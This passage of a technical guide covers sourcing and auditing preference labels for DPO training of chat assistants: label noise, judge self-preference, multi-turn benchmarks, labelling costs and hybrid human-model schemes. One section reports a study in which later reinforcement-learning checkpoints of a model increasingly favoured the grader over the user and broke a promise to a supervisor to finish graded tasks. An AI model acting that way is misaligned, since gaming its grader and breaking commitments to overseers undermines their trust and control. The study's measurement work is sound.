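*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists other corrections, which soften the labels, filter out uncertain pairs, or look for errors using how improbable each reply is under the model. They don't always help. In the planning test, one variant with softened labels scored 73.4% at 10% noise, almost ten points below plain DPO. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that dropping low-confidence pairs helped with certain types of noise, but keeping the model closer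 to its starting point did not. It seems better to fix the labels first and try a loss designed for noisy labels later.

### When the labeller also marks the test

If the labelling judge compares the new model with the old one after training, it may reward a style that the new model learned from the judge's own labels. The score can then rise without customers noticing any improvement. The same risk applies to GPT-4o in the SDPO tests.

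*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each labelled preference pairs to train its own copy of Mistral-7B, then judged both copies. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own copy exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that copy. If GPT-4o gives its copy a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same copy 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the average.

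Leakage was 5.2% after DPO, compared with 23.6% when the copies were trained to imitate text written by GPT-4o or Gemini. It was probably lower with DPO because the labeller only picked winners and wrote none of the replies. Many automatic datasets are less protected against leakage because the judge's model family also writes the chosen replies. In the imitation tests, leakage was still 8.9% with a different judge from the same series, so switching from one GPT-4 model to another is not enough to prevent it.

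Judges may also favour their own output in conversations. Ansari and colleagues had eight models each play the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. Every model then ranked all eight versions with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own consultation 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other seven judges ranked the same consultation. The judges all ranked the same text, so better writing can't explain the gap. Conversation length made no clear difference.

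The final judge should therefore come from a different company than the labeller and have written none of the replies. After their DPO training, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used both an outside model and a human expert as judges. In 100 blind comparisons, the model preferred the new rewrites 79 times and the expert 84 times. The team also counted absolutist words, a known sign of unhealthy thinking that was not in the judge's instructions, and found about half as many. Their task had only one turn, but a shop could similarly count how many customers have to repeat themselves.

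The simulator needs replacing too. In the airline and retail tests, Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, argues that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in testing. A new simulator is good enough to reject a bad model, but its results shouldn't be the only reason to release a model.

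### A model that follows its grader

A separate judge may still miss a model that has learned to do whatever it thinks is being graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

A model optimizing for the grader's preferences behaves the same as one optimizing for the user's when those preferences match. So the team made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the user or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap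 in the grader's favour would be 30 percentage points.

This gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test in which the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% after reading that it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

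The study was about reinforcement learning, in which a grader keeps scoring the model's new attempts. It did not test preference pairs, and DPO on a fixed set does not score new attempts during training. A builder can still test cases where the grader and the user want different things. If the labelling judge prefers friendly detail, for example, the test should include customers who ask for one-sentence answers. Telling the model in the prompt what a grader wants is less reliable, because the model may treat the claim as false or recognise the test.

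### Benchmarks of whole conversations

Public benchmarks offer test conversations that the builder did not help make. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* tests whether a model keeps following early instructions, remembers what users said about themselves, edits documents reliably and stays consistent. In April 2026, Muse Spark led with 75.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4%.

MultiChallenge's scoring method is worth copying. When a model judge read the conversation and graded the last reply, it matched experienced human raters 36% of the time. Scale AI then had people write a yes-or-no question for each test, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. When the judge answered these questions instead, agreement rose to 93%. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a new judge and revisions to 54 tasks, so older scores are not directly comparable with newer ones.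 A builder should therefore use the same judge and questions before and after training.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests assistants that can look things up. The simulated user starts with a vague request, then asks two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, resolved 69.6% of single requests but resolved all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations.

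The team also had a judge rate the quality of each dialogue, and the quality ranking correlated at just 0.23 with the success ranking. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality and second to last for success. It made few, coherent searches and wrote fluent answers, but these often didn't give users what they had asked for. The judge agreed with people more on success (kappa 0.68) than on quality (0.53), so success is the better measure if the builder can define it.

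*Hy-MultiTurn* covers much longer conversations. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, wants flowers for the home. A model that recommends lilies, which are poisonous to cats, fails. The best of the 22 configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. *SEQUOR* (2026) uses 50-turn conversations to test whether models follow instructions that change along the way.

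These leaderboards predate the strongest current models, but a builder mainly needs the change in one model's score. *Hy-MultiTurn* has 209 tasks, so a gain of three points could easily be luck. The benchmark may also test the wrong faults. Its developers checked 1,354 problem conversations from a real chatbot and found that fewer than half matched any of its six categories. Most of the others involved invented facts, failed tools, gaps in knowledge or safety problems. A builder can use Graf and colleagues' method of asking the same question with and without a preceding conversation to see whether training improved how the model handles conversation or just its answers in general.

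### People and live trials

A human study comes next. Participants should bring their own problems, not know which version they are using, and be free to leave at any time. In the COLLABLLM study, they had to complete at least eight exchanges. Small studies reliably detect only large effects. If people prefer the new model in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and reliably detecting a true preference of 55% takes nearly 800 comparisons.

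A company with enough customers can instead run a randomised trial like Javo's and add a version of the model that had all the same training except the preference pairs.

A disappointing result can have several causes, and the table suggests how to tell them apart.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling judge reports a big gain and another judge a small one | The model learned the first judge's taste, or the second judge misses real improvements | Have people blindly compare the replies on which the judges disagree |
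| Replies grow much longer | The labels favour length, or the tasks need more detail | Retrain on pairs of matched length and see whether task success falls |
| Training changes very little | Noisy labels, or replies too similar to teach anything | Compare audit agreement for wide and narrow score gaps; if it is poor for both, the labels are at fault |
| The model separates new pairs well but writes no better replies | Surface marks give away the label, or the pairs contain faults the model rarely makes | Paraphrase both sides and test again, then count the faults in the model's own conversations |
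| Simulated users are happy and real ones are not | The simulator is too patient, or real requests are different | Start the simulator from real opening messages, then let it leave at the rate real users do |
| Single answers improve and long conversations do not | The training contexts were too short, or the labels ignored earlier turns | Audit only the pairs whose right answer depends on an earlier message |
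| The model asks too many questions | The labels reward needless questions, or the model can't recognise a clear request | Audit the labels for clear requests; if they are right, the model needs more such pairs |

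## Cost and reliability compared with human labelling

A model judge can label a pair for about a cent, but the builder then discards many of the pairs and pays people to check some of the rest. A fairer comparison with human labelling uses the cost of one usable pair:

$$C = \frac{G + L}{k} + \frac{A}{N}$$

$G$ is the cost of generating the candidate replies, $L$ is the cost of labelling them, and $k$ is the share of pairs the builder keeps. $A$ is the total cost of the audit, which is spread over $N$ usable pairs.

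### A worked example

Pay for human labelling varies widely. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, advertised a part-time contract for ranking model outputs at CAD $30 an hour. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* reports average pay of $31 an hour in early 2026, with a range from $12 to more than $200. The example uses this $31 average.

HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) reports an average context of 2,638 characters and an average reply of 1,695, or roughly 700 and 400 tokens. Reading the context and both replies, about 1,000 words in total, takes around four minutes. Deciding and writing down a reason takes two more, so each judgement takes six minutes and costs $3.10.

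All the model calls use GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI listed in autumn 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Every judging or screening prompt includes 500 tokens of instructions. The other assumptions are:

- **Human labelling.** Three people judge each pair, and the builder keeps 80% of pairs.
- **Model judge.** The judge compares two replies in both orders and writes 300 tokens each time. The builder keeps 60%.
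- **Simulated continuations.** The builder samples four candidates and continues each one three times for two more turns. This takes 4 calls for the candidates, 48 for the continuations (24 turns with two messages each) and 12 to judge the endings, or 64 calls per context. A user message has 50 tokens, the simulator needs 200 tokens of instructions, and each judgement has 300 tokens. The best and worst candidates form one pair, and the builder keeps 60% of pairs.
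- **Logged complaints.** A model screens each conversation, writing 100 tokens, and rewrites the criticised reply when it finds a complaint. About 14% of conversations yield a pair, as in WildFeedback.
- **Audit.** Two people each check 200 pairs from a final set of 10,000. This costs $1,240, or 12 cents per usable pair.

| Method | Generation | Labelling | Share kept | Cost before audit | Cost per usable pair |
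|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelling | $0.01 | $9.30 | 80% | $11.64 | $11.76 |
| Model judge | $0.01 | $0.01 | 60% | $0.04 | $0.17 |
| Simulated continuations | $0.27 | $0.10 | 60% | $0.61 | $0.73 |
| Logged complaints | $0.01 | under $0.01 | 14% | $0.04 | $0.16 |

In the last row, only the screening cost is divided by the share kept, because the rewriting happens after the model has found a complaint.

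Human labelling costs about 70 times as much as the judge and 16 times as much as simulation. For the judge and the complaints, the audit makes up three quarters of the total cost, so a cheaper model would save little.

The cost comparison depends heavily on how fast people read. At one minute per judgement, close to the pace in *PERSONAJUDGE*, a human-labelled pair would cost about $2 and a simulated one $0.63. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, four times the price of GPT-6 Sol. Using it for all 64 calls would raise the cost of a simulated pair to about $2.45, making human labelling cheaper.

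Longer conversations shift the comparison the other way. If the context is 7,000 tokens and people read at the original speed, a human-labelled pair costs about $46, a simulated pair $2.44 and a judged pair $0.61.

Model prices also change quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the price of the cheapest version of GPT-5.6 fell by about 80% in July. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists batch processing at half the standard rate for builders who can wait for results. Repeated input is also cheaper, which can lower the cost of simulation because many of its calls repeat the same context. Input accounts for more than half the cost of simulation here.

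A judge that reasons at length can write far more than the example assumes. If it wrote 3,000 tokens instead of 300, each comparison would cost 3.4 cents instead of 0.7.

### Costs that are easy to miss

Collecting and cleaning the logs, building the simulator and writing the rubric cost about the same however many pairs are produced. A specialist who charges $200 an hour and spends a week on the rubric costs $8,000, or 80 cents per pair in a set of 10,000. That is more than the total cost of a simulated pair in the table. Training a simulator such as UserLM-8b adds computing time.

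Legal review can rule out an option. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can limit the commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Fable models, which may conflict with a shop's promises to its customers. Human labelling has similar problems, because privacy rules may prevent outside annotators from reading the conversations.

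The builder also needs money for failed training runs. These are cheaper with DPO than with older methods because DPO needs two models in memory instead of the four that classic RLHF needs, according to Xiao and colleagues. But OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, so a new builder may need to rent hardware and train an open model.

Suppose these fixed costs are $30,000 higher for simulation than for human labelling. At six minutes per judgement, simulation saves about $11 per pair and recovers the difference after roughly 2,700 pairs. At one minute per judgement, recovering it takes about 22,000 pairs. For a few hundred pairs, hiring people is probably cheaper, and they can start without a simulator.

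### Generating fewer replies

A builder can also save money by not generating pairs that would teach the model little. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOTA, a method that does this for online training, in which the model keeps generating new replies and a reward model picks the winners.

Earlier selection methods generated replies to every question and then kept the pairs with the widest score gaps. This reduced the amount of training but not the amount of generation. A pair with a wide gap can also be uninformative, since the model may already be much more likely to produce the better reply. DOTA instead uses the size of the gradient to estimate how much training on a pair would change the model.

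Calculating gradients directly takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and their colleagues show that, when the model stays close to its reference copy, they can approximate the gradient's size from the probabilities that the current model gives to the two replies. They call this measure preference perplexity. DOTA uses it to choose questions in rounds, so it generates replies for only a small share of them. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut total computation, including training, by a factor of three and maintained performance across 13 tasks.

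If the same saving applied to simulated continuations and the audit cost stayed the same, the cost of the pair in the worked example would fall from $0.73 to about $0.33. This is only a guess, since DOTA's savings come from a different kind of training. Choosing pairs with large gradients could also increase the share of wrong labels, since DPO gives mislabelled pairs extra weight.

### How often people agree with each other

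HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the better human-labelled sets for conversation. Its contexts average 3.5 turns, and its annotators for science and coding had relevant degrees or work experience. Annotators were told that the conversation might continue and that a clarifying question could be the best reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that human labels are biased towards answers that look complete, and these instructions should reduce that bias.

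Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (large disagreements count more heavily), but they calculated it after removing the labels that disagreed most. If five people rate a pair of replies −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first reply, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2. The pair then looks almost unanimous, even though two of the five preferred the first reply.

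*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports much lower agreement, at 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four annotators labelled each pair. The HelpSteer2 figure comes from differences between separate ratings, not from direct comparisons, so the two measures don't match exactly. Still, filtering probably explains much of the difference. A builder hiring one person per pair can expect agreement closer to the lower figures.

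People can disagree about a response without anyone being wrong, because one customer may want a short answer and another a detailed one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, appeared most often (90.1%), while style (5.9%) and agreement with the user (1.4%) were rare. But the annotators had instructions to focus on substance, and people don't always know or report what swayed them.

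### Model labels compared with human labels

Two studies from 2023 suggest that model labels are a realistic substitute for human ones. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained summarisation models on either human or AI preferences. People preferred both kinds of model to the starting model about 70% of the time, and liked the two kinds equally well. *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues, used language models to imitate crowdworkers at about a fiftieth of the cost. Training methods ranked in a similar order whether the labels came from people or models. But AlpacaFarm used single instructions, so it provides little evidence about long conversations.

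In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on Anthropic's conversations, using either the original human labels or labels from GPT-4o. The model trained on human labels won 51.0% of comparisons against the model before DPO, and the one trained on GPT-4o labels won 49.2%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 59.4% and 59.2%.

The small gap on Anthropic's conversations is weak evidence for either version, because neither clearly improved on the starting model. Cleaning the human labels helped more. The team trained a reward model on them, then reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with its predictions, which raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. Against these corrected labels, GPT-4o's baseline accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 78.8% for the summaries.

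For longer conversations, agreement depends a good deal on what the judge has to decide. It was highest for narrow yes-or-no questions in Scale AI's tests and for task success in *ToolTurns*.

### People also make mistakes in long dialogues

According to *DxHF* (2025), a human annotator comparing two replies has to understand the whole conversation, read both replies, find several differences and weigh them against each other. Missing one earlier message can lead the annotator to choose the wrong reply.

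*Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* gives some idea of how often human annotators make mistakes. One professional annotator and three temporary ones each recorded what the user wanted, such as a maximum price or a colour, in 288 dialogues. Their records were exactly right 73.42% of the time when they read the full dialogue, and 84.37% of the time when they read only the latest turn and a summary of the user's earlier preferences. The average time per dialogue also fell, from 51 to 37 seconds.

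Part of this improvement must come from the summary, which left the annotators with less work to do. Their mistakes are still relevant to comparing replies, even though they weren't doing that task. An annotator who overlooks the coffee-machine customer's request for emails will probably choose the friendlier reply that promises a phone call.

A builder could give annotators a similar summary with links to the original messages. But a model would probably write the summary, and if that model also misses the request for emails, the human label will contain the same mistake. Annotators should therefore read the full conversation for at least some pairs.

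### Consistency is not accuracy

A model judge can easily be more consistent than people and still be less accurate. Suppose we run a judge on the original coffee-machine case 100 times and it picks the refund 98 times. If most customers would rather have the clarifying question, those 98 answers are consistent but wrong.

Now suppose that human annotators are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two of them agree on only 68% of pairs, but a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time. If the judge is right 70% of the time and repeats the same answer on every run, three runs agree perfectly and are still right only 70% of the time. Paying for more runs removes random variation but not the judge's bias. (Human annotators can share biases too, in which case the majority vote helps less than this.)

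A judge that gives consistent labels with one prompt may give different labels when the prompt changes. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* lists sensitivity to the rubric among the common problems, along with bias and instability. It is therefore worth relabelling a sample with a reworded rubric as well as repeating the same prompt.

The judge's low cost makes up for its random errors. Offsetting 25% random noise would take four times as many pairs, or 40,000 instead of 10,000. In the worked example, judging 40,000 pairs would cost about $2,900 including the audit, compared with almost $118,000 for 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The case for human labelling therefore depends mainly on whether people avoid the judge's systematic errors, which extra pairs don't correct.

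### Sending only the difficult pairs to people

A mixed scheme uses the model for most pairs and people for the ones it probably got wrong. The method in Xu and colleagues, also called RLTHF, finds these pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores both replies in every pair.
3. If the scores strongly support GPT-4o's label, the pair stays as it is. If they strongly contradict it, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
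4. People label a batch of the doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the pairs with the most reliable model labels. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The team ran this on a random quarter of the data and had the final reward model relabel everything. People labelled 6% of Anthropic's dialogues (about 9,700 of 161,000 pairs) and 7% of the Reddit summaries. The table shows how often the DPO-trained model beat its starting version, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

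| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic's dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Corrected human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Relabelling 6% of the pairs at random can fix only about 6% of the mistakes, so it makes sense that choosing which pairs to relabel helps. When the cycle ran with no human labels, the reward model's accuracy stayed near 75% for five rounds.

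The saving looks larger than most builders are likely to get. The "human" labels came from existing datasets rather than new annotators, and they had already been corrected by reversing those that a reward model fit poorly. This makes them easier for another reward model to learn. Annotators who saw only difficult pairs would probably work more slowly and disagree more often.

Even so, the potential saving is large. In the worked example, sending 6% of pairs to three people would add about 56 cents per pair, bringing the total with a model judge to roughly 72 cents. Small datasets may benefit less, since results were worse when the team used only an eighth of the data, which was still about 20,000 dialogues.

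This kind of selection can miss confident mistakes. If GPT-4o always prefers a reply that offers a refund to one that asks a question, the reward model learns the same rule and confidently agrees with those labels, so the pairs never reach a person. Xu and colleagues check some confident pairs, but the ones they check amount to less than 0.1% of the data. A builder should also have people review a random sample, as in the blind audit, and perhaps every pair in which only one reply asks a question.

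Large AI companies also combine human and AI labelling. OpenTrain's *RLAIF vs RLHF* describes Anthropic's recent training and testing as a mixture of human feedback and AI-generated preferences. OpenTrain sells data labelling, so it has an interest in companies continuing to use human annotators. But Wang and colleagues also observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist annotators despite having the strongest models.

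### Choosing a source of labels

The table compares the five automatic signals with human labelling.

| Source of labels | What drives the cost | Typical error | Whose preference it measures | Where it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | Collecting enough similar conversations | Credits a reply for success with customers who would have bought anyway | The company's, as far as its metric captures it | High-volume services with a trustworthy outcome, ideally with randomised replies |
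| Users' reactions | Screening logs and protecting privacy | Overcounts unhappy users and rewards agreement | That of users who respond | Missed requests, tone, length and format |
| Simulated continuations | Many model calls and a realistic simulator | Assumes users who are too patient or know too much | The simulated user's and the final scorer's | Clarifying questions, tutoring and negotiation |
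| Model judge | The rubric and the audit | Favours length or familiar writing and overlooks missing questions | The judge's, guided by the rubric | Large datasets with requirements that are easy to check |
| Deliberately worsened replies | Generating flaws and confirming that they matter | Teaches the marks of spoiling | The builder's idea of a worse reply | Known faults that are easy to reproduce |
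| Human labelling | Reading time and expertise | Overlooks earlier messages and varies between annotators | The annotators', guided by their instructions | Small or specialised datasets, disputed pairs and audits |
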